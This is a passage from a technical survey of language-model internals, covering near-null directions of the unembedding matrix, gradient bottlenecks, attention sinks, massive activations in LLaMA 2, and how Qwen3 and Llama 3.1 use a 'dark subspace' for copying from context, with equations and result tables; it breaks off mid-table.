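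A long component in the hidden state cannot make up for a tiny singular value, because normalization fixes the state's length. In GPT-2 Small, the normalized state has a length of √768, or about 28, before it is multiplied by the learned weights γ. If a direction has a singular value of 0.01, removing a component as long as the entire state would give a D of 768 × 0.01², or about 0.08, so K could be at most 0.02 nats. With a singular value of 1, the limit would be 192 nats, which is too high to matter in practice. If the singular value is small enough, a component in the final hidden state can substantially affect the prediction only through the scale.

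The two Qwen models contain a few such directions, with singular values less than a twentieth of the median in their dark subspace. Two directions in Qwen3-8B account for 43% of the squared length of Xu's change, and three in Qwen3-1.7B account for 38%. When Xu left these directions out and compared the rest of the change with random changes of the same length, the ratio for K rose from 3.5 to 7.7 in Qwen3-8B and from 4.1 to 8.5 in Qwen3-1.7B. The near-zero directions had added length to the change but little to its effect, as expected from the limit.

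Xu's distinction applies to how Stolfo and colleagues identified entropy neurons, because a neuron with low logit variance that writes into the weakest directions could still shift the odds between two likely tokens. But Stolfo and colleagues also measured the loss with the scale frozen, which would have detected such a shift. Freezing the scale removed most of the neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, so "null space" is a reasonable name there.

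The name fits Pythia's weakest directions poorly, because freezing the scale removed less than half of the effect there. Xu's results suggest that some of the remainder comes from changes to the odds between likely tokens. This is still a conjecture, because Xu replaced the whole component in the dark subspace and did not test individual neurons.

LLaMA 2 may lie between the two. Cancedda found that its singular values decline only at the very end of the spectrum. Stolfo and colleagues studied only the weakest 1% of directions in the 7B model, so their finding that neurons writing to those directions act mainly through the normalization scale may not hold for the rest of the dark subspace, which is five times as large.

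## How training leaves information that the output does not express

The near-zero singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding come from training. A matrix of the same size with independent random entries has no weak directions, since its smallest singular value is about 78% of its largest. For the unembedding to hide information, training must also leave signals in the hidden state along the weak directions. Both the weak directions and the signals depend on the gradient of the loss, a vector that gives the rate at which the loss rises as each number changes. Training moves the weights in small steps against their gradient.

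### The gradient at the final hidden state

Let y be the correct next token, so that the loss is −ln p_y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is the error in the probabilities,

$$g = p - e_y,$$

where $e_y$ has a one for the correct token and zeros elsewhere. Let u be the normalized final state, with the learned weights γ folded into W_U, and let $w_t$ be the row of W_U for token t. The gradient with respect to u is then

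$$q = W_U^{\top} g = \sum_t p_t\,w_t - w_y.$$

Moving against this gradient moves the state toward the correct token's vector and away from the average of all token vectors, weighted by their predicted probabilities. The gradient's component along a singular direction $v_i$ is $\sigma_i\,(a_i \cdot g)$, so it is zero in an exact null space and close to zero in GPT-2's effective null space.

Passing the gradient back through RMSNorm, with scale s and width d, gives

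$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \frac{1}{s}\left(q - \frac{u \cdot q}{d}\,u\right).$$

The second term points along the state itself. It makes the whole gradient perpendicular to h, because a change of length alone does not affect the output. For an exact null direction v, only this term remains:

$$v \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = -\frac{v \cdot u}{s\,d}\Bigl(\sum_t p_t\,\ell_t - \ell_y\Bigr).$$

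The next-token loss can train a null direction only through the normalization scale, and only if the state already has a component in that direction. Training enlarges this component, making the model less confident, when the correct token's logit is below the probability-weighted average logit, and shrinks it when the logit is above that average. LayerNorm gives the same result for the centred state, apart from the constant β.

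In the earlier worked example, the state (2, 1, 4) gave the two tokens probabilities of 0.59 and 0.41. The gradient along the third coordinate is 0.029 if the first token is correct and −0.043 if the second is. If the model is well calibrated, meaning the tokens occur as often as it predicts, these gradients average to zero and don't push the coordinate in either direction on average. At (2, 1, 0), the gradient along the third coordinate is zero whichever token is correct.

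In the models that Xu studied, by contrast, most of the dark subspace affects the logits through W_U. If tokens occur with the predicted probabilities, the average squared gradient along a direction is twice the Fisher term F for a unit step in that direction. Xu found that random steps in the dark subspace change the prediction more than random steps elsewhere, so the gradient at the normalized state is larger in the dark subspace than in an average direction.

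### Training signals from later positions

The final hidden state affects only the prediction at its own position, because no attention layer follows it. At an earlier layer, attention can carry the state to later positions, whose losses then contribute to its gradient. If $h_i^{l}$ is the state at position i after layer l, and $\Delta_j$ is what the next layer adds at position j, the gradient of the total loss is

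$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i^{l}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i^{l+1}} + \sum_{j \ge i}\Bigl(\frac{\partial \Delta_j}{\partial h_i^{l}}\Bigr)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_j^{l+1}}.$$

Each layer adds its output to the state, so part of the gradient passes back unchanged. The rest passes back through the attention heads and MLPs that read the state, so its direction depends on their weights as well as on W_U. If a head at the 40th token reads the 12th token's state along a direction that W_U maps to zero, the loss at the 40th token can train the 12th token's state along that direction.

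A signal learned in this way can persist to the final layer after the model last uses it, because cancelling it could lower the next-token loss only by changing the layer normalization scale.

### Why the unembedding does not learn to read everything

Training also changes W_U, so a direction that previously had no effect on the logits can come to affect them. *Probability Signature* (Yao and Xu, 2025) gives a formula for how each row changes. Training moves the row for "cup" towards the hidden states that precede "cup" in the text, and away from every hidden state in proportion to the probability that the model gives "cup" there. If the states before "cup" have a larger total component along some direction than all the states weighted by those probabilities, the row gains a component along that direction.

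A null direction therefore lasts only if the hidden state's component along it is uncorrelated with the remaining prediction errors. Suppose training also adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared entries of W_U. Where the gradient is zero,

$$W_U v = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(u \cdot v)\,g\bigr].$$

If the component along v does not help to predict the next token, the right side is zero and W_U maps v to zero. This can hold for information used only at later positions. It also holds for a constant vector, once the model's average predictions match the token frequencies. It could also hold for a signal that the model is overconfident, if the errors that occur with it favour different tokens in different contexts and cancel on average.

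The equation only roughly describes real models, since most training methods apply weight decay differently and stop before the gradient reaches zero. GPT-2 also uses its unembedding matrix to embed input tokens, which adds a second gradient to the matrix's rows.

### The output layer as a gradient bottleneck

*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) argues that the output layer slows training because it discards most of the error. The error g has one number for every vocabulary token, but the gradient that reaches the hidden state has only d numbers. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models, Godey and Artzi found that the part of g that W_U⊤ maps to zero is about 95 to 99% as long as g. The surviving part is at right angles to the lost part, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of g. The surviving part is therefore about 14 to 31% as long as g, more than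 the 1 to 5% that subtraction would give. This roughly agrees with the cosine similarities of 0.1 to 0.3 that they report.

The null space of W_U, discussed so far, consists of changes to the hidden state that leave the logits unchanged. The lost part lies in a different null space, made up of logit patterns that no small change to the hidden state can produce. The bottleneck is therefore not evidence that hidden states contain unexpressed information.

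Godey and Artzi's main training experiment does bear on null directions. They trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters each and a width of 4,096, limiting the rank of W_U to between 32 and 4,096. At rank 32, W_U has an exact null space of 4,064 dimensions. The loss fell with every increase in rank, and the full-rank model reached the rank-32 model's final loss about 16 times as fast. But limiting the rank also restricts which predictions the model can make, and this restriction, rather than the gradient, may have slowed training.

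In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) separated the two effects in much smaller models. One version limited the rank of W_U. Another computed predictions and trained W_U as usual, but removed the gradient to the hidden state along W_U's weakest singular directions and rescaled the rest to keep its overall size. In a model with 2.26 million parameters and a width of 96, removing the gradient along the weakest 48 directions raised the loss by 0.059 nats, while limiting W_U to rank 48 raised it by 0.180 nats.

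The first figure suggests that the weaker half of the directions receives a useful training signal, although its confidence interval includes zero if we exclude the random seed that Murugan used to tune the learning rates. The results were clearer in a still smaller model, with a width of 32, whose loss rose by 0.063 without the gradient along the weakest 16 directions and by 0.202 without the gradient along the weakest 28. We can't infer much from either model about the weakest 5% of directions in a large one.

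Murugan also showed that the error that cannot reach the hidden state still trains W_U. Removing this error from W_U's update raised the small model's loss by 0.63 nats. There is good evidence that limiting W_U's rank does harm, but the claim that losing the error itself makes training inefficient remains unproven.

As a second piece of evidence, Godey and Artzi trained a transformer on a synthetic language in which every text repeats a single token. The transformer failed to learn the language with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, although each token occurred about 300 times. Murugan points out that these occurrences came from only about five texts per token, so the model may have seen too few separate examples.

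### Pythia's hidden states ahead of its unembedding

Information can also be present in the hidden states before W_U has been trained enough to express it in the output. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen et al., 2026) compared hidden states and unembeddings from different stages of Pythia's training. One test used 320 prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the correct next word is "are", not "is". The table gives accuracy at step 512 of 143,000. Chance accuracy is 50%.

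| Model | Linear probe on the final state | The model's own W_U | Best W_U from another intermediate checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 97% | 50% | 49% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 93% | 50% | 49% |

By step 2,000, both models' own unembeddings selected the right verb every time. In controls for Pythia-6.9B, probes given only the words of the prompt, or random numbers, stayed near chance, so the original probe's accuracy depended on something the network had computed. That probe could use any direction, while W_U could distinguish the two verbs only along the difference between their rows.

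Some gaps lasted to the end of training. For prompts such as "The author that admires the senators", a probe on Pythia-6.9B's final state was always right, but W_U gave the correct verb form a higher logit than the incorrect one only 75% of the time. The correct form was never the model's top-ranked token. If both forms were very improbable, the loss did little to separate them, because a token that does not occur contributes very little to the error g when the model gives it almost no probability.

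He and colleagues also decoded fixed hidden states with the W_U of another checkpoint. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, decoding Pythia-1B's step-256 states with the W_U from step 1,000 instead of their own lowered the next-token loss by 1.50 nats. Only 2.3% of the predictions were in English, the main language of Pythia's training data. For English, the same swap raised the loss by 0.73 nats, and the best W_U, from step 512, lowered it by only 0.05 nats. The W_U rows for tokens of other languages may develop later because those tokens are rarer, but He and colleagues could not separate the effects of language, script and frequency.

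A later W_U could do better just because its logits are larger or its coordinates have rotated. He and colleagues therefore adjusted each exchanged W_U to match the original in its average row, overall scale, row lengths or orientation, one at a time. None of these adjustments changed which checkpoint's W_U worked best with the step-256 or step-512 states, so no single difference explains why a later W_U suits them better. These controls used mostly English and Russian text, for which the step-512 W_U worked best with step-256 states. They don't directly test the 1.50-nat gain from the step-1,000 matrix.

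Alignment did matter for the fully trained W_U. Applying this matrix to Pythia-1B's step-1,000 states raised verb accuracy from 80.0 to 92.5%, but accuracy fell to 56.6% when He and colleagues first rotated the matrix to match the step-1,000 W_U. The improvement therefore came from the final matrix's orientation, not from how its token vectors are arranged relative to one another.

To test whether the lag depends on how fast W_U learns, they trained models with 31 million parameters and changed only W_U's learning rate. At a quarter of the normal rate, decoding step-256 states with the W_U from step 512 instead of step 256 lowered the loss by 0.91 nats, and the gain survived the alignment controls. At four times the normal rate, each checkpoint's own W_U decoded its states best. This is causal evidence that a slow-learning W_U leaves information unexpressed, but it comes from one small model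 size and one run per setting. The final losses differed by less than 0.06 nats, so the lag had little lasting effect on loss.

### When weak directions appear

Measurements by He and colleagues partly show how W_U's singular values develop during training. At steps 150 and 1,000 of OLMo-2-7B's training, 512 of its 4,096 directions accounted for nearly all the variation between token vectors. At the end of training, 512 directions accounted for only 26 to 41% in the larger models they studied. Many of OLMo's directions were therefore very weak early in training and grew stronger later. One possible reason is that training moves W_U's rows only along hidden states the model produces, which may vary in few directions at first.

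In the 31-million-parameter models, a higher learning rate for W_U also spread the matrix's strength over more directions, so the learning rate, like dropout, can change the singular values. But these measurements describe the spectrum as a whole and do not show when the near-zero values at its end appeared.

### Possible origins of hidden signals

Some of the content in a null direction may be left over from initialization or from signals that earlier layers use. Random initial weights write to null directions from the start, and the loss provides almost no gradient through the final state to remove their output. Weight decay still shrinks these weights. At the peak learning rate in He and colleagues' small models, a weight with no gradient would shrink to 37% of its size in 10,000 steps, and full Pythia training takes 143,000 steps. Under settings like these, leftovers from initialization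 should mostly disappear, but remnants of the earlier layers' signals can persist because training maintains the weights that write them.

Leftovers do not explain entropy neurons, because these neurons keep large weights despite weight decay. Training may keep a null space because it is useful for changing the layer normalization scale without favouring particular tokens. The gradient formula supports this, since it implies that training enlarges a null component where the model is overconfident. However, Pythia's entropy neurons partly regulate confidence through the scale even though W_U's singular values do not drop sharply, so a near-null space is not strictly necessary. Training GPT-2 from the start with a fixed scale would be a better test. If the dozen near-zero singular values still appeared, the usefulness of changing the scale could not be their cause.

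Neither account fits the dark subspace in Xu's models, where the weak directions help to separate likely tokens. Xu suggests an explanation based on theoretical work by Thrampoulidis (2024) and by Zhao and colleagues (2024) on simplified models. If "cup" follows a context 60% of the time and "glass" 40%, the loss is lowest when their logits differ by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If "seventeen" never follows it, lowering its logit always reduces the loss further. In these models, the part of W_U that excludes implausible tokens therefore grows throughout training, while the part that sets the odds between plausible ones stays finite. The first part could become the strong singular directions and the second the weak ones.

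Xu's results support the prediction for the weak directions. In all ten models, the share of the prediction change that fell between the two leading candidates, relative to random changes, was larger in the weakest band than in the strongest. Xu did not establish that the strong directions exclude implausible tokens. The simplified theory also sharply distinguishes tokens that follow a context from tokens that never do, but most long contexts in real text occur only once. Researchers could test the theory more directly by using Pythia's public checkpoints to measure whether the directions that exclude implausible tokens keep growing while those that separate likely ones level off.

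## The first token in LLaMA 2 and surplus attention

Attention heads and MLPs in earlier layers may also read the dark subspace. Cancedda suspected that models use it to store features of the whole text without disturbing the next-token prediction, unless the components that write into it are useless. He tested this on the LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The models did depend on the dark subspace, but mainly because of one large vector at the first token, which serves as an attention sink.

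### Where surplus attention goes

An attention head at position i gives every token j up to that position a score $s_{ij}$, the dot product of a query vector computed at i and a key vector computed at j. The softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head adds up the tokens' value vectors $v_j$ in those proportions:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\,v_j.$$

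A head's attention weights always add up to one, so low scores for every token don't switch the head off. If 100 tokens all score zero, each gets a weight of 1%, and the head adds the average of their values to the hidden state even though none of them is relevant. This can change the next-token prediction.

Now suppose the text also has a first token with a score of 6 and a value vector close to zero. It takes 80% of the attention, and the head's output shrinks to a fifth of its previous size. If one of the other tokens is relevant and scores 10, that token takes 98%, and the head copies from it as usual. The first token suits this role because every later position can attend to it.

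*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that works this way. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, it attends to the marker that begins every text. In the paper's example, the marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest.

### Filtering the hidden states

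Cancedda divided the singular directions of W_U into twenty bands, as Xu later did, and built filters that keep only the part of a vector in the strongest k bands. He did the same for the embedding matrix, which turns input tokens into the first hidden states and is separate from W_U in LLaMA 2. A third kind of filter removes only the part that is dark for both matrices. If dark signals were noise, removing them would hardly change the loss.

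He ran the models on 405 English web prompts (13,268 tokens in total) and filtered either the output of one MLP or the whole hidden state after one layer. For comparison, he removed the same number of random directions.

In the 13B model, the MLPs in layers 0 and 3 (counting from zero) mattered far more than the rest. When the layer-3 MLP's output was filtered, the loss stayed high until the filter let through the dark subspace. Removing only the part of that output that is dark for both matrices also did more damage than removing random directions.

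The model depends mostly on what the layer-0 MLP writes in the stronger directions of W_U, although the MLP's weights had suggested that it, too, writes strongly into the dark subspace. When Cancedda filtered the MLP's output, the loss recovered steadily once about 40% of W_U's directions were restored.

Filtering the whole hidden state after layer 3 also raised the loss sharply, even when the filter removed few directions. Up to about layers 20 to 25 of the model's 40, removing the directions that are dark for both matrices did more harm than removing random ones.

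These results come from the first token. Its hidden state is unremarkable for the first few layers, until the layer-3 MLP adds a very long and almost entirely dark vector. The vector stays through most of the network. In the last few layers, MLPs and attention heads cancel it and write the model's prediction of how a text begins. In the 7B model, the layer-1 MLP writes the corresponding vector. In the 70B model, the MLPs in layers 2 and 8 build it in two steps, and this vector is dark for W_U but not for the embedding matrix.

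Cancedda reasons that what heads read from a sink should disturb the next-token prediction as little as possible, which would explain why the vector is dark. This explanation is incomplete because a head multiplies the first token's state by its own value and output matrices before adding the result at other positions, and these matrices could make a dark vector visible. At the first position, the late layers cancel the vector before it reaches W_U, though its darkness may still limit the effect on the prediction if the cancellation is imperfect.

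### Isolating the first token

When every hidden state is filtered, the damage could come from the first token or from the others. To separate the two, Cancedda exchanged the filtered components between texts, giving each token the component from the same position and layer in another text. Every text starts with the same marker, and the first token can attend only to itself, so its state is identical in every text. The exchange therefore disturbs every token except the first.

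Removing the dark component had caused a sharp rise in loss, but exchanging it did not. When Cancedda filtered only the first token's state, loss again rose sharply. He concluded that the main function of the dark subspace is to make attention sinks possible.

This is good evidence that the first token's vector matters and that most of the damage does not come from text-specific dark signals at other tokens. Other tokens could still carry a dark signal that is shared across texts, because an exchange would preserve it. Removing the dark component from every token except the first would test for that.

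### Filters that spare the dark subspace

If the dark subspace matters mainly because of the sink, the model should still work when other weak directions are removed. Cancedda built filters that keep the strongest k bands and the dark band but remove everything in between. Removing 1,280 of the 13B model's 5,120 directions (25%) this way after layer 12 raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74. The geometric mean of the correct token's probability fell by about 24%, so the filter noticeably harmed the model, but the model still worked. Results were similar for the 7B and 70B models and on a sample of 117 programming prompts.

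The effect is easy to see in generated text. Cancedda removed 10% of the directions after layer 3 while the 13B model continued a prompt about watching grizzly bears in Alaska.

| Directions removed | Continuation |
|---|---|
| Dark for both matrices | Strings of stray letters and numbers |
| Random | A grammatical but endlessly repeated question about beauty |
| Weak for W_U, sparing the dark subspace | A coherent paragraph about grizzly bears |

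He suggests that heads without a sink copy too much from earlier tokens, which would explain why the model often repeated itself when he removed dark signals. But the model also repeated itself after the random removal, so repetition is not specific to the loss of a sink.

### Other heavily attended tokens

A few tokens besides the first attract attention from many later positions. They appear as bright bars in a plot of the attention weights, and Cancedda suspected that they were additional sinks. In the 13B model, he selected cases where a token received more than 1.8% of the attention of later tokens on average, with little variation. This gave 12,236 of 404,748 combinations of token and layer, or 3%.

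From about layer 13 onwards, the dark part of these tokens' hidden states had a considerably larger norm, relative to the rest of the state, than it did for tokens in general. But like other tokens' states, theirs had a cosine similarity close to zero with the first token's state, so if they are sinks, they use other directions in the dark subspace. Cancedda left open whether they are sinks. Later work on Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 has linked dark signals at other tokens to copying from the context.

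### Two coordinates that set the scale

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, appear to have found the same vector while looking for individual coordinates with extreme values, which they call massive activations. In LLaMA 2 13B, they found two, at coordinates 2,100 and 4,743, and only at the first token. Their average values were −1,277.5 and −787.8, while a typical coordinate has a size of about 0.4. Both first appear in the output of the fourth layer, which Cancedda calls layer 3.

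These two coordinates alone give the first token's state a scale of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1277.5^2 + 787.8^2}{5120}} \approx 21.$$

Before multiplying by the learned weights γ, RMSNorm turns the first token's two large coordinates into about −61 and −38. It shrinks a coordinate of 0.4 to 0.02, and even one of 51, the next largest that Sun, Chen and colleagues list for this model, to 2.4. The normalized state therefore consists almost entirely of the two large coordinates.

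The two values also barely change between texts, with standard deviations of about 1% of their averages. The first token's state is always the same when the text starts with the usual marker, but a text can begin with any word if the software omits the marker. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, 2026) put every token of the vocabulary first in seven Llama and Qwen models, and at least 98% of the tokens developed massive activations. In LLaMA 2 7B, the states of tokens with massive activations differed before the MLP that creates the large values and pointed in nearly the same direction afterwards.

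Sun, Chen and colleagues set the two coordinates to fixed values at the layer where they first appear. They then measured perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

| Change to the two coordinates | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to their averages | 4.88 | 71.92% |
| Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |

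Replacing these coordinates with their averages would have suggested that the model doesn't need them, although it cannot function without them. Setting the same number of ordinary coordinates to zero had no effect, but this is a weak control because it removes a far shorter vector. The vector these coordinates form gives later layers no information about the text. It works more like a stored parameter, and the information lies in which heads attend to it and when.

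The explanations "control of the scale" and "channel for later computation" both apply here. The vector raises the scale, which suppresses the rest of the state, and heads detect its direction through their key matrices. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the first token of Llama 3 8B has a very long hidden state but unusually short keys and values. It attracts attention despite its short key because the key points in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries. Because its value is short, a head that attends to it adds little to the state.

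Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in LLaMA 2 7B, the contributions to a head's output from tokens with massive activations were nearly identical at every position and similar across texts, so they amount to a constant bias. To test whether models need such a bias, they trained a small GPT-2 in which each head has an extra learned key and value that belong to no token. It performed as well as the standard model but developed no massive activations. A model that instead had a dedicated sink token at the start of each text still developed them.

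Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations*, provide separate evidence about the scale from models that generate video. Setting the large coordinate to zero at selected tokens made the next layer's updates to those tokens 1.3 to 1.5 times their normal size. Raising it to 2.5 times its highest value reduced the updates to about half. A large coordinate can therefore weaken what later components write at its own position, in addition to attracting attention from other positions.

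### How an MLP makes the vector

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced how the MLP creates such large values in LLaMA 2 7B. Each of its internal units multiplies two projections of the normalized state $\tilde h$, one of which first passes through a nonlinear function. For the tokens in question, that function changes its input very little, so each output coordinate is approximately a quadratic function of the state. For the massive coordinates, a single direction s dominates:

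$$\mathrm{MLP}(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2.$$

Because the output scales with the square of the cosine similarity to s, a state with a similarity of 0.8 produces an output 64 times as large as one with a similarity of 0.1. All the massive coordinates share nearly the same s and differ mainly in $\lambda_k$, so they appear together and in fixed proportions.

The first token reliably lines up with s because it can attend only to itself. Its attention weights all equal one, so each attention layer applies the same linear map to its normalized state in every text. Full stops and line breaks can behave similarly if heads in the early layers attend mostly from these tokens to themselves.

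Sun, Canziani and colleagues find the source in the 13B model at the layer-3 MLP, in agreement with Cancedda. They count attention layers and MLPs as separate blocks, which makes this MLP block 8 of 80. Blocks 78 and 79, an MLP and an attention layer, then add nearly opposite values and cancel the vector. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer and keep a stable direction afterwards.

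### Sinks without massive activations

LLaMA 2 depends on its massive activations, but other models can form sinks without them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model from scratch, most of them on 100 billion tokens. The table shows the largest coordinate in the hidden states and the share of attention heads with a sink.

| Version | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest coordinate |
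|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with RMSNorm before each component | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each component's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| S-shaped function instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each head that depends on the hidden state | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

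An extra normalization limits how much a component can add at once, so the very large values do not build up, but the sinks remain. The version with an S-shaped function has no vector-wide scale and has the most sinks. GPT-2 fine-tuned to run without normalization also kept most of its sinks. The last two versions have larger coordinates than the standard model but fewer sinks.

Massive activations and normalization are therefore one way to build a sink, and training finds others when it has to.

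### Rival explanations for sinks

If the surplus-attention account is right, sinks should disappear when a head can reduce its output in another way. Two experiments support this. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which keeps each weight between zero and one but doesn't make the weights add up to one, and found no sinks in models with up to 1 billion parameters. Sinks also became rare with the gate in the table above, which lets the model reduce a head's output directly. A gate that did not depend on the hidden state left 41% of heads with a sink, so the reduction in sinks seems to come from switching heads on and off according to the text.

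Barbero and colleagues accept that sinks let heads do almost nothing, but ask why models need so many idle heads. They argue that attention mixes information between tokens, and that too much mixing over many layers would make the tokens' states hard to tell apart. They derive an upper limit on how much changing one token can affect another. To calculate it, they multiply the attention weights along each path between the two tokens, then add up the products for all paths. If a sink takes 80% of the attention at each of three steps, the product for a path that avoids it is at most 0.2³, or 0.8%.

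Changing one word in Gemma 7B's input, such as "greatest" to "best", affected the hidden states of other tokens much more widely when the text had no marker at its start. But this may simply be because removing the marker breaks a model that has always seen it. In models with 120 million parameters, trained for the same study with the marker always in first place, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

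The argument also predicts more sinks in larger models. With a strict threshold of 80% of a head's attention, Barbero and colleagues found sinks in 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. This fits their account, but the increase could also occur because larger models have more specialized heads that are idle in any given text.

The evidence on text length conflicts. Barbero and colleagues trained small models on 5 billion tokens each and found almost no sinks with a context of 128 tokens but many with longer contexts, as the over-mixing explanation predicts. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found sinks in 42 to 46% of heads in their 7B models, whether the maximum context was 256 or 4,096 tokens. The share fell to 13% when they excluded the loss at the first 1,023 positions from training, and perplexity did not get worse. If models needed sinks mainly to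 prevent over-mixing in long texts, these models should have kept them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby tokens when distant ones are irrelevant. The two groups' models differ too much in size and training for either result to refute the other.

Another proposal concerns training and applies more to massive activations than to sinks. A token that many later positions attend to collects gradients from all of them. Because RMSNorm divides gradients by the scale of the hidden state, a long hidden state protects the token from very large gradients. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, attribute this idea to Chen and colleagues (2026). Chen and colleagues reportedly weakened the gradients that flow through the value vectors and found that massive activations shrank while sinks persisted.

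McClendon and colleagues tested the relationship by removing large coordinates one at a time. The product of the gradient's length and the scale stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, whichever coordinate they removed. This confirms that the protection depends on the overall scale, as the formula for the gradient implies, but it doesn't show that training makes the state long for this reason.

They did find that weight decay limits how large the activations become. In a small model, the typical size of the sink token's coordinates kept rising when they switched off weight decay partway through training, and fell when they left it on. The peak value of the largest coordinate was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where λ is the strength of the decay, so quadrupling the decay would halve the peak. Which coordinates grow seems to be random, since three copies of Pythia 410M trained from different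 random seeds had none of their three largest coordinates in common.

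## Copying from context in Qwen3 and Llama 3.1

When Cancedda swapped dark components between texts at every token except the first, LLaMA 2's average loss did not rise sharply. But an average over web text can hide a function that only a few predictions need, such as copying a name from earlier in the text. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) tested for such a function in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The experiments left the first token's state unchanged, so its role as an attention sink cannot explain the results. Disturbing the dark components of the other tokens almost stopped Qwen from copying and had a milder effect on Llama.

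### Exchanging dark components in repeated text

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes how two attention heads can copy a repeated sequence. An early head adds information about the previous token to each token's hidden state. When a token appears again, a later head attends to a position whose previous token matches it, and raises the logit of the token at that position. In "lamp river … lamp", the hidden state at "river" contains information about "lamp", so at the second "lamp" the later head attends to "river" and raises its logit.

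Kuleshova and colleagues generated 128 sequences of 64 random tokens, each followed by a second copy of itself. Copying is the only way to predict the second half, and models normally do it almost perfectly. Over four consecutive layers, the researchers then replaced the dark component of each state h with that of the state h′ at the same position in another sequence:

$$\hat h = \|h\|\,\frac{h_\perp + h'_{\mathrm{dark}}}{\|h_\perp + h'_{\mathrm{dark}}\|},$$

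where $h_\perp$ is the part of h outside the dark subspace. In both models the dark subspace has 205 of the 4,096 dimensions. The formula restores each state's original length, so the exchange leaves the scale unchanged at the point where it takes place.

In Qwen3-8B, exchanging all 205 directions, starting at any layer from 4 to 20, brought copying accuracy close to zero, a drop of up to 95%. Llama's accuracy fell less. Exchanging only the weakest 64 or 128 directions also impaired copying in Qwen, but to a lesser extent.

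The main results leave out the first four and last four layers, where an exchange can do much more general damage. In the last four, it considerably raised both models' loss on ordinary text, because the dark components have some effect on the logits through W_U. At the final layer, these components make up 77% of the hidden state's length in Qwen and 58% in Llama, and their contribution to the logits is 11% as long as the full logit vector in Qwen and 25% in Llama. An exchange in the first four layers harmed Llama but hardly affected Qwen.

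### A control with equal general damage

A model that has become worse at everything will also copy worse. To separate this general damage from a specific effect on copying, Kuleshova and colleagues measured how much each dark exchange raised the loss on Wikipedia text. As a control, they looked for a band in the middle of W_U's spectrum whose exchange raised that loss by the same amount, to within 0.01 nats. If the dark exchange impairs copying more than the control does, general damage can't explain the difference.

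The control left Qwen's copying largely intact. In Llama, too, accuracy fell more under the dark exchange than under the control in every window. The exception was the loss on the repeated half at layers 24 to 27, which the control raised more than the dark exchange did.

The middle bands usually had to be much larger than the dark subspace to do the same general damage. At layers 16 to 19 of Qwen, the matching band had 3,690 directions, so exchanging 90% of the state's directions did as much general damage as exchanging the weakest 5%. Band size also varied erratically between neighbouring windows. It was 205 at layers 8 to 11, the smallest size allowed, 2,706 at layers 12 to 15, and 205 at layers 20 to 23. The match may therefore depend on small differences in loss.

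In most windows, the general damage was modest. On four collections of text, the altered models still made better predictions than smaller models from the same families, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. This is compatible with Cancedda's result, since few words in ordinary text can be predicted only by copying. He also exchanged components after one layer at a time, so later layers could have restored what was lost. Exchanging them over four layers makes that harder. Cancedda did not test copying separately, so LLaMA 2 may use the dark subspace to copy too.

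### Passages that contradict the model's memory

The next experiment paired questions with deliberately false passages. In one example from the NQ-Swap dataset, the question is who played Crocodile Dundee, and the passage has Gyanendra of Nepal in place of Paul Hogan. The ConflictQA dataset contains similar conflicts. Kuleshova and colleagues used 400 examples from each dataset and counted how often the model assigned a higher probability to the passage's answer than to the answer it gave without a passage. A model that could not use the passage at all should score close to zero.

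For comparison, they asked yes/no questions without a passage, such as whether Tokyo is in Japan. These questions test recall, and guessing would get about 50% right.

The texts differ in length, so the researchers shuffled the dark components among the tokens within each text instead of exchanging them between texts. They chose new middle bands to match the damage from shuffling. The table gives the share of examples in which the model preferred the passage's answer. For the recall questions, it gives the share in which the model preferred the correct answer, as a range across three datasets.

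| Model and task | Unchanged | Layers 16–19, control | Layers 16–19, dark | Layers 20–23, control | Layers 20–23, dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, NQ-Swap | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Qwen, ConflictQA | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
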